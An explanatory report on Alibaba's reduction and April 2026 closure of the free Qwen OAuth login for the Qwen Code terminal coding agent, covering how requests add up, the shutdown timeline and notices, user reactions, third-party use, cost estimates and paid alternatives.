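# The end of Qwen Code's free tier in April 2026

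## What Qwen Code is and how its free login worked

Qwen Code is an open-source coding agent from Qwen, the AI model team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It runs in the terminal, where programmers type commands. Until April 2026, anyone with a qwen.ai account could sign in from the program and use Alibaba's hosted models for free. Alibaba cut the daily allowance from 1,000 requests to 100 on 13 April and discontinued the free login, Qwen OAuth, on 15 April, according to the README in the project's code repository.

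A coding agent gives a language model tools to read, edit and run code, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished. Each call is one request, and Alibaba limited free use by the number of requests.

### The program, the weights and the hosted service

"Free Qwen" could mean the program, the downloadable model weights, or inference on Alibaba's computers through Qwen OAuth. Only the last of these ended. Inventive HQ, a vendor's blog, attributes nearly all of the "Qwen is dead" talk that followed to people confusing the program with the hosted login.

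Qwen (2025) released Qwen Code on 22 July 2025 as a companion tool to Qwen3-Coder, a model for agentic coding announced in the same post. The team had forked the tool from Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, meaning they copied Google's code and developed the copy separately. The team called Gemini CLI "Gemini Code" in the post, an error that the programmer Simon Willison corrected. He also noted that Gemini CLI's Apache 2.0 licence allows such a fork.

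Most of Qwen's changes concern how the program and the model communicate. To open a file, a model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, and the program has to find that call in the surrounding text. Qwen adapted the prompts and the calling format to Qwen3-Coder, and its README still describes its main contribution as parser-level work of this kind. Qwen also merged Google's later improvements, at least at first. The notes for version 0.0.6, which the tracking site NewReleases republishes, list merges from Gemini CLI 0.1.15 and 0.1.17.

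The program does not need Alibaba's servers and works with any provider that supports the OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini protocols. Development has continued since the login closed, and NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.23.2* lists the changes in a release from September 2026.

Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm, separately offered the weights of Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct on the public repositories Hugging Face and GitHub. In February 2026, the parent company announced in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.5, A Natively Multimodal Model Built For High-Efficiency Inference* that it was doing the same with a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Both names include parameter counts. In the newer model's name, 397B means it has 397 billion parameters, and A17B means it uses 17 billion of them at each step.

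Anyone may download these files, but few people have the hardware to run them. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the 480-billion-parameter model as too large for standard GPUs. Willison put the Qwen3.5 download at 807 GB. Compressed versions range from about 94 GB to 462 GB, and even the smallest, which keeps roughly one bit per parameter, is too large for an ordinary laptop's memory.

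Smaller Qwen models can run on a well-equipped desktop. Qwen's README explains how to run Qwen3 32B through Ollama or vLLM, two programs that serve models locally, without an API key or cloud account. The loss in quality was noticeable but not severe in the one comparison published there. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Qwen Code scored 37.5% with the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder and 31.3% with a 30-billion-parameter version. Alibaba continued to release weights after April. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes its August 2026 release of weights for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and a related 27-billion-parameter model.

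Qwen Code is a free program, but the model it uses is too big to run at home, so it relies on hosted inference. The user's machine sends text to Alibaba, whose computers run the model and send back the output. Each request costs Alibaba money, unlike a download that someone else stores and runs. When Qwen Code first appeared, Alibaba did not include any free inference. In a copy of the README from 3 August 2025, Qwen told users to apply to Alibaba Cloud for an API key, a credential usually tied to a billing account, and to put it in their settings before starting.

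### How one instruction becomes many requests

A language model only produces text, so Qwen Code has to carry out the actions. When a user types an instruction, Qwen Code sends it to the model in a first request, along with a list of the available tools. The model's output is either a final answer or a tool call, such as "read this file". If it is a tool call, Qwen Code runs it on the user's machine, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back as a second request. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

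In the 30 January announcement that presented the program to a wider public, Qwen (2026) described an agent that draws up a to-do list, reads and writes files, runs scripts and debugs its own errors. By default, the user confirms risky steps. Alibaba Cloud's help page *Qwen Code* describes the program asking for permission to create, write and run files. A setting called YOLO mode removes these confirmations, so the program can keep sending requests to the model with nobody at the keyboard.

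Here is an illustration with an assumed count. A programmer asks the agent to fix one failing test, and the model's twelve outputs, one per request, are these:

1. Search the project for the test.
2. Read the test file.
3. Read the function that it tests.
4. Read a helper file.
5. Run the test to see the error.
6. Edit the function.
7. Run the test again, which still fails.
8. Read a configuration file.
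9. Edit the function a second time.
10. Run the test, which now passes.
11. Run the whole test suite.
12. Report what changed.

If a task takes 12 requests, an allowance of 1,000 requests a day covers about 83 tasks, and an allowance of 100 covers about 8. But tasks vary a great deal, and a change that touches many files could easily take 60 requests, so an allowance of 100 would cover only one.

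Users did not always expect requests to add up this way. Qwen warned near the top of the August 2025 README that the program may make several API calls per cycle, and Alibaba Cloud's help page explains why Qwen Code uses tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so quickly. This happens partly because the program resends the growing conversation at each step. The twelfth request in the example therefore carries far more text than the first, but each counted as one request under the free login.

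### Signing in with Qwen OAuth

Qwen added the free login in version 0.0.6, as change 225 in the release notes. The best available date for the change is 8 August 2025, from ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* (2026), a machine-written post that gets the opening allowance wrong. The date is plausible because the 3 August copy of the README mentions only API keys. If the date is right, the program existed for 17 days without the free login, and the login then lasted a little over eight months.

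OAuth is a common standard that lets a program act for an account without handling its password. Qwen's *Authentication* page marked it as the recommended method while the login was available. According to the page at that time, the program opened a login page in the browser on first start, the user signed in with a qwen.ai account, and the program saved the credentials so that the user rarely had to sign in again.

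The login used a device-code flow, according to the documentation of OpenClaw (2026), another agent that supported the login. In such a flow, the program gets a one-time code from the login server and sends the user to a web page to approve it. The program keeps checking with the server until the user approves the code. The server then issues an access token, a long string of characters that identifies the account and is unrelated to tokens of text.

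Qwen Code stored the access token in a file in the user's home directory and sent the token with every request, so Alibaba's servers could identify the account and count the request against its daily allowance. Access tokens expire, so Qwen Code renewed them automatically. According to its documentation, Roo Code, a separate coding agent that could read the same file and use the same free access, renewed the token 30 seconds before it expired.

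The free login appealed to users because they had no API key to manage and no bill. But someone had to complete the browser step, which Qwen warned was typically impossible on remote machines, in containers and in automated test systems. It directed those users to an API key instead.

The design also gave Alibaba full control over access. A stored access token works only while the server accepts it, so Alibaba could close the service without changing the copy of Qwen Code on anyone's computer. The later edition of Qwen's *Authentication* says that stored tokens might work briefly after the cutoff, but that the servers would reject new requests.

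### The allowance before April 2026

The free tier was cut twice, the second time in April 2026. For the first several months, the free login allowed 2,000 requests a day and at most 60 a minute. Roo Code's documentation lists both figures, with no limit on tokens, and describes the offer as available "during a promotional period". The limit of 2,000 a day still appeared in a line of OpenClaw's documentation dated 17 January 2026 and in the README for version 0.9.1, from early February, which is preserved in Pkg Stats' package listing, *@qwen-code/qwen-code*.

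Within days of that version, Qwen cut the free quota from 2,000 requests a day to 1,000. NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.10.0-preview.0* lists the cut as change number 1730. Qwen (2026) announced it to users on 9 February in the last line of a four-item summary and gave no reason. The limit of 60 requests a minute did not change.

Qwen's announcement of 30 January does not fit this sequence, because it already includes a promise of 1,000 free requests a day even though it is dated about a week before the change. The most likely explanation is that someone corrected the post afterwards. In the same post, Qwen committed to "an open-source and free strategy" and gave the free requests as its first example. Qwen did so shortly before the first cut and less than three months before closing the login.

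In terms of the illustration above, the successive allowances come out as follows.

| Requests a day | Period | Tasks of 12 requests | Tasks of 60 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | until early February 2026 | 166 | 33 |
| 1,000 | early February to 13 April 2026 | 83 | 16 |
| 100 | 13 to 15 April 2026 | 8 | 1 |

Most programmers working at their own keyboards probably didn't notice the February cut, since few people fix 83 failing tests in a day. It mattered more to anyone running the agent unattended, because a script making the full 60 requests a minute would use up 1,000 requests in about 17 minutes.

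Alibaba had a second free offer, which is easy to confuse with the login. Its cloud platform, Model Studio, gave users in its Singapore region a million free tokens for models such as Qwen3-Coder. On 30 March 2026, two weeks before the April cut, Alibaba Cloud's help page still listed the login's full allowance of 1,000 calls a day and described it as separate from the Model Studio quota.

The models behind the login improved while the allowance shrank. Roo Code lists two from the earlier period, qwen3-coder-plus and the faster qwen3-coder-flash, both able to take in a million tokens at once. OpenClaw's users also got a vision model. Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted counterpart of the downloadable 397-billion-parameter model, appeared in the README's news on 16 February 2026. ai-suka lists it among the models the login served, but Qwen's README entry does not mention the login.

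The last addition was Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba launched on 2 April. Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) classes it as proprietary, so users could not download its weights if free access stopped. In a weekly update, Qwen offered it in Qwen Code as "free to use", with 1,000 calls a day and a million-token context. The Qwen blog's index dates that update to 8 April, five days before the daily allowance fell to 100 calls.

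## The shutdown of 13 to 15 April 2026

Alibaba cut the free login to 100 requests a day on Monday 13 April 2026 and closed it on Wednesday 15 April.

The news list in Qwen's README has separate dated entries for the cut and the closure. But most of what Qwen published afterwards leaves out the cut, including its weekly update of 16 April and its sign-in guide. Someone who read only those two would conclude that the allowance fell from 1,000 to nothing on 15 April. *Is Qwen Code Still Free?*, Sean's post on the Inventive HQ blog, treats the cut and the closure as separate steps but dates only the closure.

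Unlike the February cut, the April cut was enough by itself to stop some ordinary interactive use. In *the free ai coding agents are getting scarce* (2026), a blog post of 21 April, Ludditus reports making 117 requests in one session and 355 in another, and never reaching the old limit of 1,000. With 100 requests a day, the shorter session would have stopped before the end and the longer one would have taken four days.

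### The wording of the notices

In the README entry of 13 April, Qwen called the cut a "policy update", described the quota as "adjusted", and offered no alternative to users who needed more than 100 requests. Two days later it announced that the free tier "has been discontinued" and gave users four alternatives. They could subscribe to the Coding Plan, Alibaba Cloud's monthly subscription for coding agents. They could also switch to OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models through one account, or to Fireworks AI, which runs models for customers, or use their own API key.

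Qwen also announced the closure inside the program, in the weekly update and in the sign-in guide, with some differences.

| Notice | What Qwen told existing users | Where Qwen sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, README, 13 April | The allowance was now 100 requests a day | No alternative given |
| Qwen, README, 15 April | The free tier had ended | Coding Plan, OpenRouter, Fireworks AI, own API key |
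| Message in the program | The free tier had ended on 15 April | Coding Plan, OpenRouter, Fireworks AI, another provider |
| Qwen, weekly update, 16 April | The free tier had ended, but they could use their "remaining quota" | Alibaba Cloud Bailian, OpenRouter, Fireworks |
| Qwen, sign-in guide | Stored access tokens might work briefly | Coding Plan, OpenRouter, Fireworks AI, another provider |

The promise about "remaining quota" is unclear. The free login had a daily allowance, so users had no balance to use up over the following weeks. The team may have meant whatever was left of that day's 100 requests, or it may have been loosely describing access tokens that the server had not yet rejected. The second reading would match the sign-in guide.

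In the weekly update, Qwen first recommended pay-as-you-go access to Bailian, the Chinese name for Model Studio, whereas the README notice put the fixed-price Coding Plan first. Either option would have made former free users Alibaba Cloud customers, but someone who rarely used the agent would have had good reason to prefer paying by use.

Readers of the weekly update could easily have missed the news. The title was about three new features, and Qwen mentioned the closure in the last sentence of an introductory paragraph, after "Additionally". A fuller notice, headed "Important Announcement", came below the new features and bug fixes.

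In the README entry of 15 April, Qwen told users to run `qwen auth` to choose a new provider. It has since removed that command, and in the current sign-in guide it tells users to start the program and type `/auth` instead, which was already the instruction in the program's own message.

### How much warning users had

Users had at most two days' warning of the closure and may have had none. The 13 April entry in the current README contains no notice that the free tier was about to end. If Qwen published nothing else that day, it announced each step only on the day it took effect.

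A developer on Juejin, a Chinese site for developers, however, reports that the 13 April notice also gave 15 April as the end date for the free tier. If so, Qwen gave two days' warning of the closure, but still none of the cut.

The Juejin version is probably closer to what Qwen published on 13 April, because it puts the closure in the future tense, which a developer summarising events afterwards would have had little reason to do. The README does not rule this out. An earlier copy of the repository, in another GitHub user's account, has the same short entry for 13 April, but it also has the 15 April entry, so it dates from after the closure. Qwen could have shortened the first entry by then.

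Some evidence suggests that Qwen edited old entries. In the 2 April entry, Qwen tells users to get an API key for Qwen3.6-Plus and doesn't mention the free login, even though it was advertising the model as free in Qwen Code on 8 April. Someone may have removed a reference to the login after it stopped working.

ai-suka's machine-written article offers another hint. It cites pull request 3217, a proposed change to the project's files, with the date 13 April. According to the title it gives, the change was to documentation and pointed users who had exceeded their quota to OpenRouter and Fireworks. If the title is right, the team was already sending people to those two companies on the day of the cut. ai-suka treats this pull request as the cut itself, which is doubtful, since Alibaba counted requests on its servers and could not have lowered the limit by editing documentation.

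What Qwen published on GitHub did not reach everyone who used the program. Ludditus missed the cut to 100 and reports that the program showed no notice of any current or coming change until the message that the free tier had already ended. Someone who had installed Qwen Code and worked in the terminal had little reason to keep checking the project's README.

A bug in the program may have made the cut harder to notice. Qwen lists a fix in version 0.14.5, released in the week of the closure, for undetected rate-limit errors in streamed answers, which could make the program fail silently. Qwen does not connect the bug to the free login, but a user who ran out of requests on 13 or 14 April could have seen the agent stop without learning why.

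### The reason Qwen gave

Qwen gave no reason in the README, the weekly update or the sign-in guide. Sean quotes an issue, a public discussion page on the project's GitHub site, where the team described the change as "a product strategy adjustment to better manage the free tier usage and costs".

The quotation is second-hand, and it is unclear which step it was meant to explain. Sean applies it to both, but also describes the issue as about a "policy adjustment", which is close to the "policy update" of the 13 April entry, so the team may have written it to explain the cut. The word "manage" also suits reducing a free tier better than abolishing it.

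If the quotation is accurate, the team itself gave cost as part of its explanation. But the quoted sentence has no figures for users, requests or spending, and "product strategy adjustment" could refer to a shortage of computing capacity as easily as a decision to sell more subscriptions. ai-suka is more definite, calling the free tier a subsidy to attract users that Alibaba withdrew because inference is expensive. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures from Alibaba to support it.

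The timing suggests that Alibaba had decided to close the free tier before it cut the allowance. The new limit of 100 requests per account was 90% lower than the old one. Alibaba would have needed more than two days of data to find out whether it could afford a smaller free tier, so the reduced allowance looks more like a short transition than a failed experiment.

### How the cutoff worked

After the closure, people who started Qwen Code with the old login saw the message "Qwen OAuth free tier was discontinued on 2026-04-15," followed by an instruction to run `/auth` and choose another provider. Ludditus quoted the full message, and Qwen now lists the error among the common problems in the README.

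By ai-suka's account, Alibaba changed the program as well as blocking access on its servers, and handled new and existing users differently.

ai-suka attributes the program's part to pull request 3291 of 15 April, which it describes as a "soft cutoff". The change worked as follows:

- An existing user saw the warning at every start, but the program went on using the stored access token until the server rejected it.
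- Someone without a stored token could no longer sign in. Qwen moved the free login to the bottom of the sign-in menu with the label "Discontinued", and selecting it produced a warning instead of opening the browser page.
- The program also stopped automatically setting up web search through DashScope, Alibaba Cloud's interface for its models.

The change touched 27 files, by the same account, seven of them for translations of the program's text.

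First-hand sources support part of this. The warning ai-suka gives matches Ludditus' copy word for word. The sign-in guide matches ai-suka's account of stored access tokens, and Qwen puts "Discontinued" in its heading for the free login. Only ai-suka reports the label's place in the menu, the refusal of new sign-ins and the change to web search. Below the warning, the guide still has instructions for the old browser sign-in, probably left over from an earlier edition.

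It is unclear how long stored access tokens lasted. Alibaba could end a user's access either by refusing requests or by refusing to renew the token. Version 0.14.4, also from that week, fixed a crash that occurred when the server's reply to a renewal request was empty. Qwen does not link this fix to the shutdown, but some users' logins may have ended with a crash before they saw any explanation.

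Users who kept an old copy of Qwen Code would have avoided the new warning but still lost the service, as would users of other agents that used its login, such as Roo Code. When a script was running overnight, nobody was there to type `/auth` and pick another provider. Sean writes that the error broke many workflows overnight, but doesn't say how many.

Sean points out that the existing installation, settings and history still worked once the user connected the program to another source of inference, and estimates that connecting it took about ten minutes. That may be fair for someone who already had an API key and was willing to pay, but it leaves out the time needed to compare providers or to set up a local model on suitable hardware.

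ai-suka also reports that Qwen kept the sign-in code so that it could use it for paid tiers later. The current guide fits with the code still being there, since Qwen continues to explain where to start the browser sign-in. It does not mention a paid version of the login. Keeping working code is often less trouble than taking it out, so its survival is weak evidence of a plan to charge for it.

### The help page that still offered 1,000 free calls

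Alibaba Cloud was still advertising the free login 27 days after its closure. A copy of its Qwen Code help page from 12 May 2026 listed 1,000 free calls a day in the heading for the sign-in method, the section on free quotas and an FAQ answer.

Although the copy was recent, the page's "Last Updated" date was still 30 March, so Alibaba Cloud had not revised the text. Qwen made no exception for Alibaba Cloud customers in any of its notices, and the help page offered the same qwen.ai login that the team had closed, so the page was not a sign that free calls were still available somewhere.

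The most likely explanation is that Alibaba Cloud's help pages and the Qwen Code repository were updated on different schedules. A newcomer who followed Alibaba Cloud's instructions would have installed the program, typed `/auth` and looked for Qwen OAuth, only to find that the free calls no longer existed.

### How users reacted

Ludditus was angry mainly about how Alibaba had closed the service. "This isn't how you discontinue an offer in a civilized way!" Ludditus wrote, and concluded that Alibaba could not be trusted. The blogger had started using Qwen Code only because Kimi, a rival company's chatbot, recommended it over Kimi's own paid coding agent and cited the 1,000 free requests. The blogger found it better than expected.

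The free tier closed while Ludditus was still trying to fix a bug that left the mouse pointer showing "wait" over a working application. Ludditus tried Amazon's Kiro, which had a small monthly allowance, and then Gemini CLI, before settling for a workaround. Ludditus also put Qwen's chatbot on a personal boycott list, but restored it as a backup in an update to the same post because it was still free and good enough at technical questions.

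The Juejin developer was much calmer. The post doesn't complain about Alibaba and consists mostly of settings for other services. The developer first connected Qwen Code to a free Qwen model on OpenRouter and remarked that free APIs always have some limits. The developer then got Qwen Code working with LongCat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, and used it instead of Alibaba's model.

A user posted the news on the discussion site Hacker News on 16 April under the title "Tell HN: Qwen Free Tier Is Discontinued", according to the references in ai-suka.

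Alibaba also had defenders, though the two clearest defences come from a company blog and a machine-written article. Sean argued that headlines such as "Free Qwen Is Dead" exaggerated, since only the hosted login had ended. That is correct, but it doesn't address Ludditus' complaint about the lack of warning. ai-suka praised the shutdown as a well-documented and gradual wind-down, yet called the cut "sudden" elsewhere in the same article. The software change could reasonably be called gradual, because it let old access tokens run until the server refused them, but the free service went from 1,000 requests a day to none within two days.

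Ludditus did not intend to pay Alibaba or anyone else for a replacement. Ludditus considered paid coding agents unsuitable for business use because they upload the customer's code and the provider can close an account.

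## Who used the free login and what it cost to provide

The only explanation attributed to the Qwen team mentions the cost of the free tier. Whether cost is a convincing reason depends on how many free requests Alibaba was serving, including those that didn't come from Qwen Code, and how much each one cost.

### Other programs that used the login

OpenClaw, for example, does far more than write code, and people often leave it on all day. Its documentation covers keeping its central process running in the background. In January 2026, a contributor called mukhtharcm added the free Qwen login as a plug-in that came with the program but was off by default. According to OpenClaw's help page *Qwen*, the program could also reuse the credentials of someone who had already signed in to Qwen Code.

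At least three developers wrote plug-ins that brought the free login to OpenCode, a separate coding agent. *opencode-qwen-auth* (bad-noodles, 2026) presented a free Qwen account as a replacement for a paid API key. *Qwen Code OAuth Plugin for OpenCode* (gustavodiasdev) advertised 1,000 free requests a day with Qwen3.6-Plus. *@dvaji/opencode-qwen-auth* (dvaJi, 2026) spread requests across several Qwen accounts, so that one person could get more than one daily allowance.

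Interest in the free login continued until shortly before it closed. On 25 March, a user of ZeroClaw, another agent, asked for a proper setting for the Qwen login (*Use QWEN_OAUTH_REFRESH_TOKEN*, 2026). AISBF, a program that puts many companies' models behind one interface, added the login some time after 4 April and still listed the allowance as 1,000 a day.

Alibaba was therefore paying for requests from programs it did not write and could not update. An always-on agent that makes one request every 90 seconds makes 960 a day, almost the whole daily allowance.

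It is unknown how much of the traffic came from these programs. The plug-in by bad-noodles had no stars on GitHub and the one by dvaJi had one star when a directory last indexed them, so they probably had few users. ZeroClaw had more than 31,000 stars, but it works with many providers, and a star only means somebody bookmarked the project.

### Whether other programs were the reason

Qwen Code's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* has no rule of its own for or against using the login from other programs, and refers people who signed in with a qwen.ai account to the general Qwen Terms of Service. Not all the plug-in developers assumed they had permission. One of them, bad-noodles, had worked out the login by reverse engineering and warned users that Alibaba "could restrict third-party access at any time". Alibaba Cloud's guide to using Qwen models in OpenClaw recommended the paid Coding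 Plan to frequent users.

Any link between third-party use and the end of the free login is an inference, because Qwen did not mention other programs in its notices about the closure, and the sentence about cost that Sean quotes from GitHub does not mention them either.

The inference is reasonable, since always-on agents and people with several accounts are the most likely to make a free tier expensive. But OpenClaw had dropped the login about two weeks before Alibaba cut the allowance to 100. OpenClaw Report (2026), a news site about the program, lists the removal among the breaking changes in release 2026.3.28. By mid-April, only people with older versions of OpenClaw could still have been using its original Qwen plug-in.

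The removal might also mean that OpenClaw's developers knew the login was going away. The release described the login as deprecated, a term developers use for a feature they intend to remove. Frulloni's *How to Migrate OpenClaw from Qwen Portal Auth to Model Studio* explained that OpenClaw was moving to Model Studio API keys, the kind of access that Qwen itself was standardising on. It is unclear whether Alibaba had asked for the change.

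Alibaba could also have tried to block the other programs and keep the login for Qwen Code. That would have been difficult, because some of them used Qwen Code's stored credentials and imitated its requests. Still, Alibaba ended the service for everyone, so third-party use is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What a heavy user cost at list price

Alibaba's price for Qwen3.6-Plus gives a rough upper estimate of what an ordinary heavy user cost to serve. The model launched on 2 April at 2 yuan per million input tokens and 12 yuan per million output tokens, according to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) gives the same input price, and Alibaba Cloud's official product page, *qwen3.6-plus*, still lists both prices.

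The estimate uses these assumptions:

- The user makes all 1,000 requests in a day, and Qwen3.6-Plus answers every one. Both are assumed.
- Each request contains 20,000 input tokens, which is an assumed average for an agent that resends the conversation and parts of the code.
- Each answer contains 500 output tokens, also assumed. Most answers in a coding task are short tool calls.
- Alibaba's ordinary mainland price applies, with no discounts.
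- A dollar is worth 6.87 yuan, the rate CnTechPost used on 2 April.

The input for one request then costs 20,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.04 yuan, and the output costs 500 × 12 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.006 yuan, for a total of 0.046 yuan, or about two-thirds of a US cent. A user who made 1,000 requests a day would have received inference worth 46 yuan ($6.70) a day, or about $200 over 30 days. At 100 requests a day, it would have been worth 4.60 yuan (67 cents) a day, or about $20 over 30 days.

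The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only the item named in the first column.

| Case | Requests a day | Yuan a day | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 1,000 | 46.00 | 6.70 |
| Allowance after 13 April | 100 | 4.60 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 output tokens per request | 1,000 | 64.00 | 9.32 |
| 100,000 input tokens per request | 1,000 | 206.00 | 29.99 |
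| Qwen3.5-Plus instead of Qwen3.6-Plus | 1,000 | 18.40 | 2.68 |

The output assumption may be too low for difficult tasks. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, customers also pay for the text a model produces while reasoning, which can be much longer than the final answer.

Long conversations could make a bigger difference. The free login had no limit on tokens, and Alibaba charges four times as much per token once a Qwen3.6-Plus request has more than 256,000 input tokens. A request with 300,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 2.42 yuan, about 53 times as much as the request in the basic estimate. A hundred of these would cost more than five times as much as 1,000 ordinary requests. Few people would work this way all day, but cutting the number of requests still did not tightly limit Alibaba's costs.

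Qwen3.5-Plus, one of the models previously offered through the login, costs 0.8 yuan for input and 4.8 for output on the current price list, for requests of up to 128,000 input tokens. According to ai-suka, Qwen3.6-Plus became available through the free login on 2 April. If the older model had the same price then, Alibaba began giving away a model priced two and a half times as high less than two weeks before it cut the allowance. But the higher price doesn't prove that the newer model cost more to run, since Alibaba might have expected customers to pay more for it.

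### Why Alibaba's own cost was lower

The list price includes any margin Alibaba earns and does not reflect the savings from caching. Most of the text in an agent's request repeats the previous request, so a server that has stored its earlier calculations can reuse them and process only the new text. Alibaba Cloud charges 10% of the normal input price for text it retrieves from such a cache.

If 90% of the input in the basic estimate came from the cache, 1,000 requests would cost 13.60 yuan ($1.98) instead of 46 yuan, and 100 requests would cost about 20 cents. The 90% share is another assumption, though plausible for a long task, and these figures leave out the small surcharge for storing text in the cache.

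Alibaba's other prices also suggest that its costs are well below the list price. In mainland China, it sells Qwen3.6-Plus at half price to customers who submit their requests in a batch and can wait for the answers. Unless Alibaba loses money on those jobs, running the model costs it no more than half the list price, at least when it can choose when to do the work.

Alibaba Cloud's Coding Plan offered up to 90,000 requests a month and costs $50, according to Sean. At the token counts assumed above, 90,000 requests would cost about $600 at the list price of Qwen3.6-Plus, or about $240 at that of Qwen3.5-Plus. Alibaba must have expected most subscribers to use a small part of their allowance, or its costs must have been far below list price, and probably both were true.

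Free users were unlikely to reach their limit. Ludditus's sessions of 117 and 355 requests would have cost about $0.78 and $2.38 at list price, and much less with caching. People who tried Qwen Code once and didn't return cost Alibaba almost nothing afterwards.

The cut to 100 requests therefore saved money mainly on a minority of heavy users. If those users were the reason for the cut, it should have solved most of the problem, except for people with several accounts or unusually long conversations. Alibaba still closed the login two days later, so cost per user explains the cut better than it explains the closure.

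### The missing number of users

A few dollars a day per user would matter to a company of Alibaba's size only if there were a great many users. If 10,000 users had each made 100 requests a day, they would have received $6,700 worth of inference a day at list price, or about $2.4 million a year. A million such users would have received about $244 million worth a year. Both user counts are hypothetical.

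Alibaba does not appear to have published how many people used the free login or how many requests they made. The closest public figure is the 23,400 GitHub stars that ai-suka reports for Qwen Code, but stars are a poor guide to the number of users. Estimating the total cost would also require the average number of tokens per request and Alibaba's real cost per token, neither of which is public. The free login could therefore have cost Alibaba anything from a negligible amount to a serious expense.

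### Computing capacity and prices in spring 2026

A free request also costs Alibaba less when the computers would otherwise be idle, because it then pays for little more than extra electricity. If paying customers are waiting to use them, each free request costs Alibaba the revenue it could have earned, and the list price becomes a more realistic measure of the cost.

There is fairly good evidence that Alibaba Cloud was short of capacity. In March it announced price rises of 5% to 34% for AI computing, storage and other services, to take effect on 18 April, three days after the free login closed. In a notice quoted in heise online's *Alibaba Cloud increases prices by up to 34 percent*, the company blamed growing demand for AI and higher hardware costs. Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) reported that Tencent raised its cloud prices too,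 so the pressure was not unique to Alibaba.

TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI computing and storage prices by up to 34%* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Bailian (Model Studio) had its fastest growth on record in the first quarter and that Alibaba Cloud was moving "limited AI computing resources" towards services that charge by the token. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Hikes AI Computing, Storage Prices by Up to 34%* gives much the same account and links the growth to agents, which became popular over the Lunar New Year holiday.

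These two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation. TechNode relied on Cailian Press and Yicai Global relied on The Paper, both Chinese news outlets whose unnamed sources may have been the same people. *Alibaba Cloud lifts prices, blames AI and hardware costs*, daily.dev's summary of an article in The Register, reports that Alibaba had been rationing GPU access in favour of customers who spent heavily. It also reports criticism that the price rise looked opportunistic, because Alibaba had previously boasted of using its hardware more efficiently than others.

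A shortage would give Alibaba a clear reason to close the free login even if each user cost very little, because the same chips could serve Bailian's paying customers, assuming the two services could share them. A shortage would also explain why Alibaba did not settle for the smaller allowance, since even 100 requests a day from each free account would have used capacity it could sell.

None of the reports mentions Qwen Code, though, and the price rises applied to rented hardware and storage, not to the tokens that coding agents use. Alibaba Cloud's current page lists Qwen3.6-Plus at its launch price. Alibaba also now sells an updated Qwen3.5-Plus, dated 20 April, five days after the closure, at the same price as the February version. If Alibaba was short of computers for running its models, it did not respond by charging more for these two.

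## What users were offered instead

After 15 April 2026, nearly every way of connecting Qwen Code to a hosted model cost money. The exceptions were a free Qwen model on OpenRouter and a small trial quota for new Alibaba Cloud customers. People with suitable hardware could also run a model on their own computers.

| Option | Who runs the model | How the user pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
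| Coding Plan | Alibaba Cloud | $50 a month | No refunds and no unattended use |
| Alibaba Cloud API key | Alibaba Cloud | By the token | The bill is hard to predict |
| OpenRouter | Various hosting companies | By the token, with some models free | Hosts of free models may train on prompts |
| Fireworks AI | Fireworks AI | By the token | Only the models that Fireworks hosts |
| Another provider's API key | That provider | Usually by the token | Often means giving up Qwen's models |
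| Own machine | The user | Hardware and electricity | Slower, with a weaker model |

Qwen's README now recommends the API key, as Qwen once recommended the free login.

### The Coding Plan

The Coding Plan is the closest paid equivalent of the free login because both are limited by requests rather than tokens. Fla's *Alibaba Cloud Model Studio introduces Qwen Coding Plan subscription*, a February 2026 news item on a software directory, listed two tiers, Lite at roughly $10 a month and Pro at roughly $50. It said the plan allowed up to 90,000 requests a month.

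The limit of 90,000 requests applied only to Pro. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan* (2026), a page on its international site, also lists limits of 6,000 requests in five hours and 45,000 a week. Alibaba Cloud estimates that a simple task usually takes 5 to 10 requests and a complex one 10 to 30 or more.

At first, subscribers could choose between only two models, both from Qwen. By the end of March, Alibaba Cloud had added Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models from three other Chinese companies. By May it also offered Qwen3.6-Plus, the last model added to the free login.

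The version of Pro sold on Alibaba Cloud's Chinese site still had the same limits in late November, according to the company's *Coding plan overview*. It cost 200 yuan a month, or about $29 at the exchange rate used for the cost estimates above. Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ* says overseas customers can buy it too, but suggests the international version to anyone with account problems or a slow connection.

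Subscribers cannot get a refund, share their account or use the plan for automated scripts. Alibaba Cloud enforces the ban on scripts partly by rejecting requests from general-purpose tools such as curl. It also adjusts how many requests a subscriber can run at once based on server load. On the Chinese site, subscribers allow Alibaba Cloud to use their inputs and the models' output to improve its models. They can withdraw this permission only by giving up the plan, and the withdrawal does not cover data they have already provided.

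The rule against scripts conflicts with Qwen's own advice. In its sign-in guide, Qwen recommends the Coding Plan or an API key for automated test systems, and explains how to set up the plan for scripts. Someone who followed those instructions could lose the subscription for breaking Alibaba Cloud's terms. For unattended work, a pay-as-you-go key is the safer choice.

### The closure of the Lite plan

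Alibaba Cloud's Lite plan gave subscribers 18,000 requests a month for $10. The company stopped selling it to new customers on 20 March, while the free login still allowed 1,000 requests a day. Existing subscribers could still renew or upgrade at the end of March, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview* (2026).

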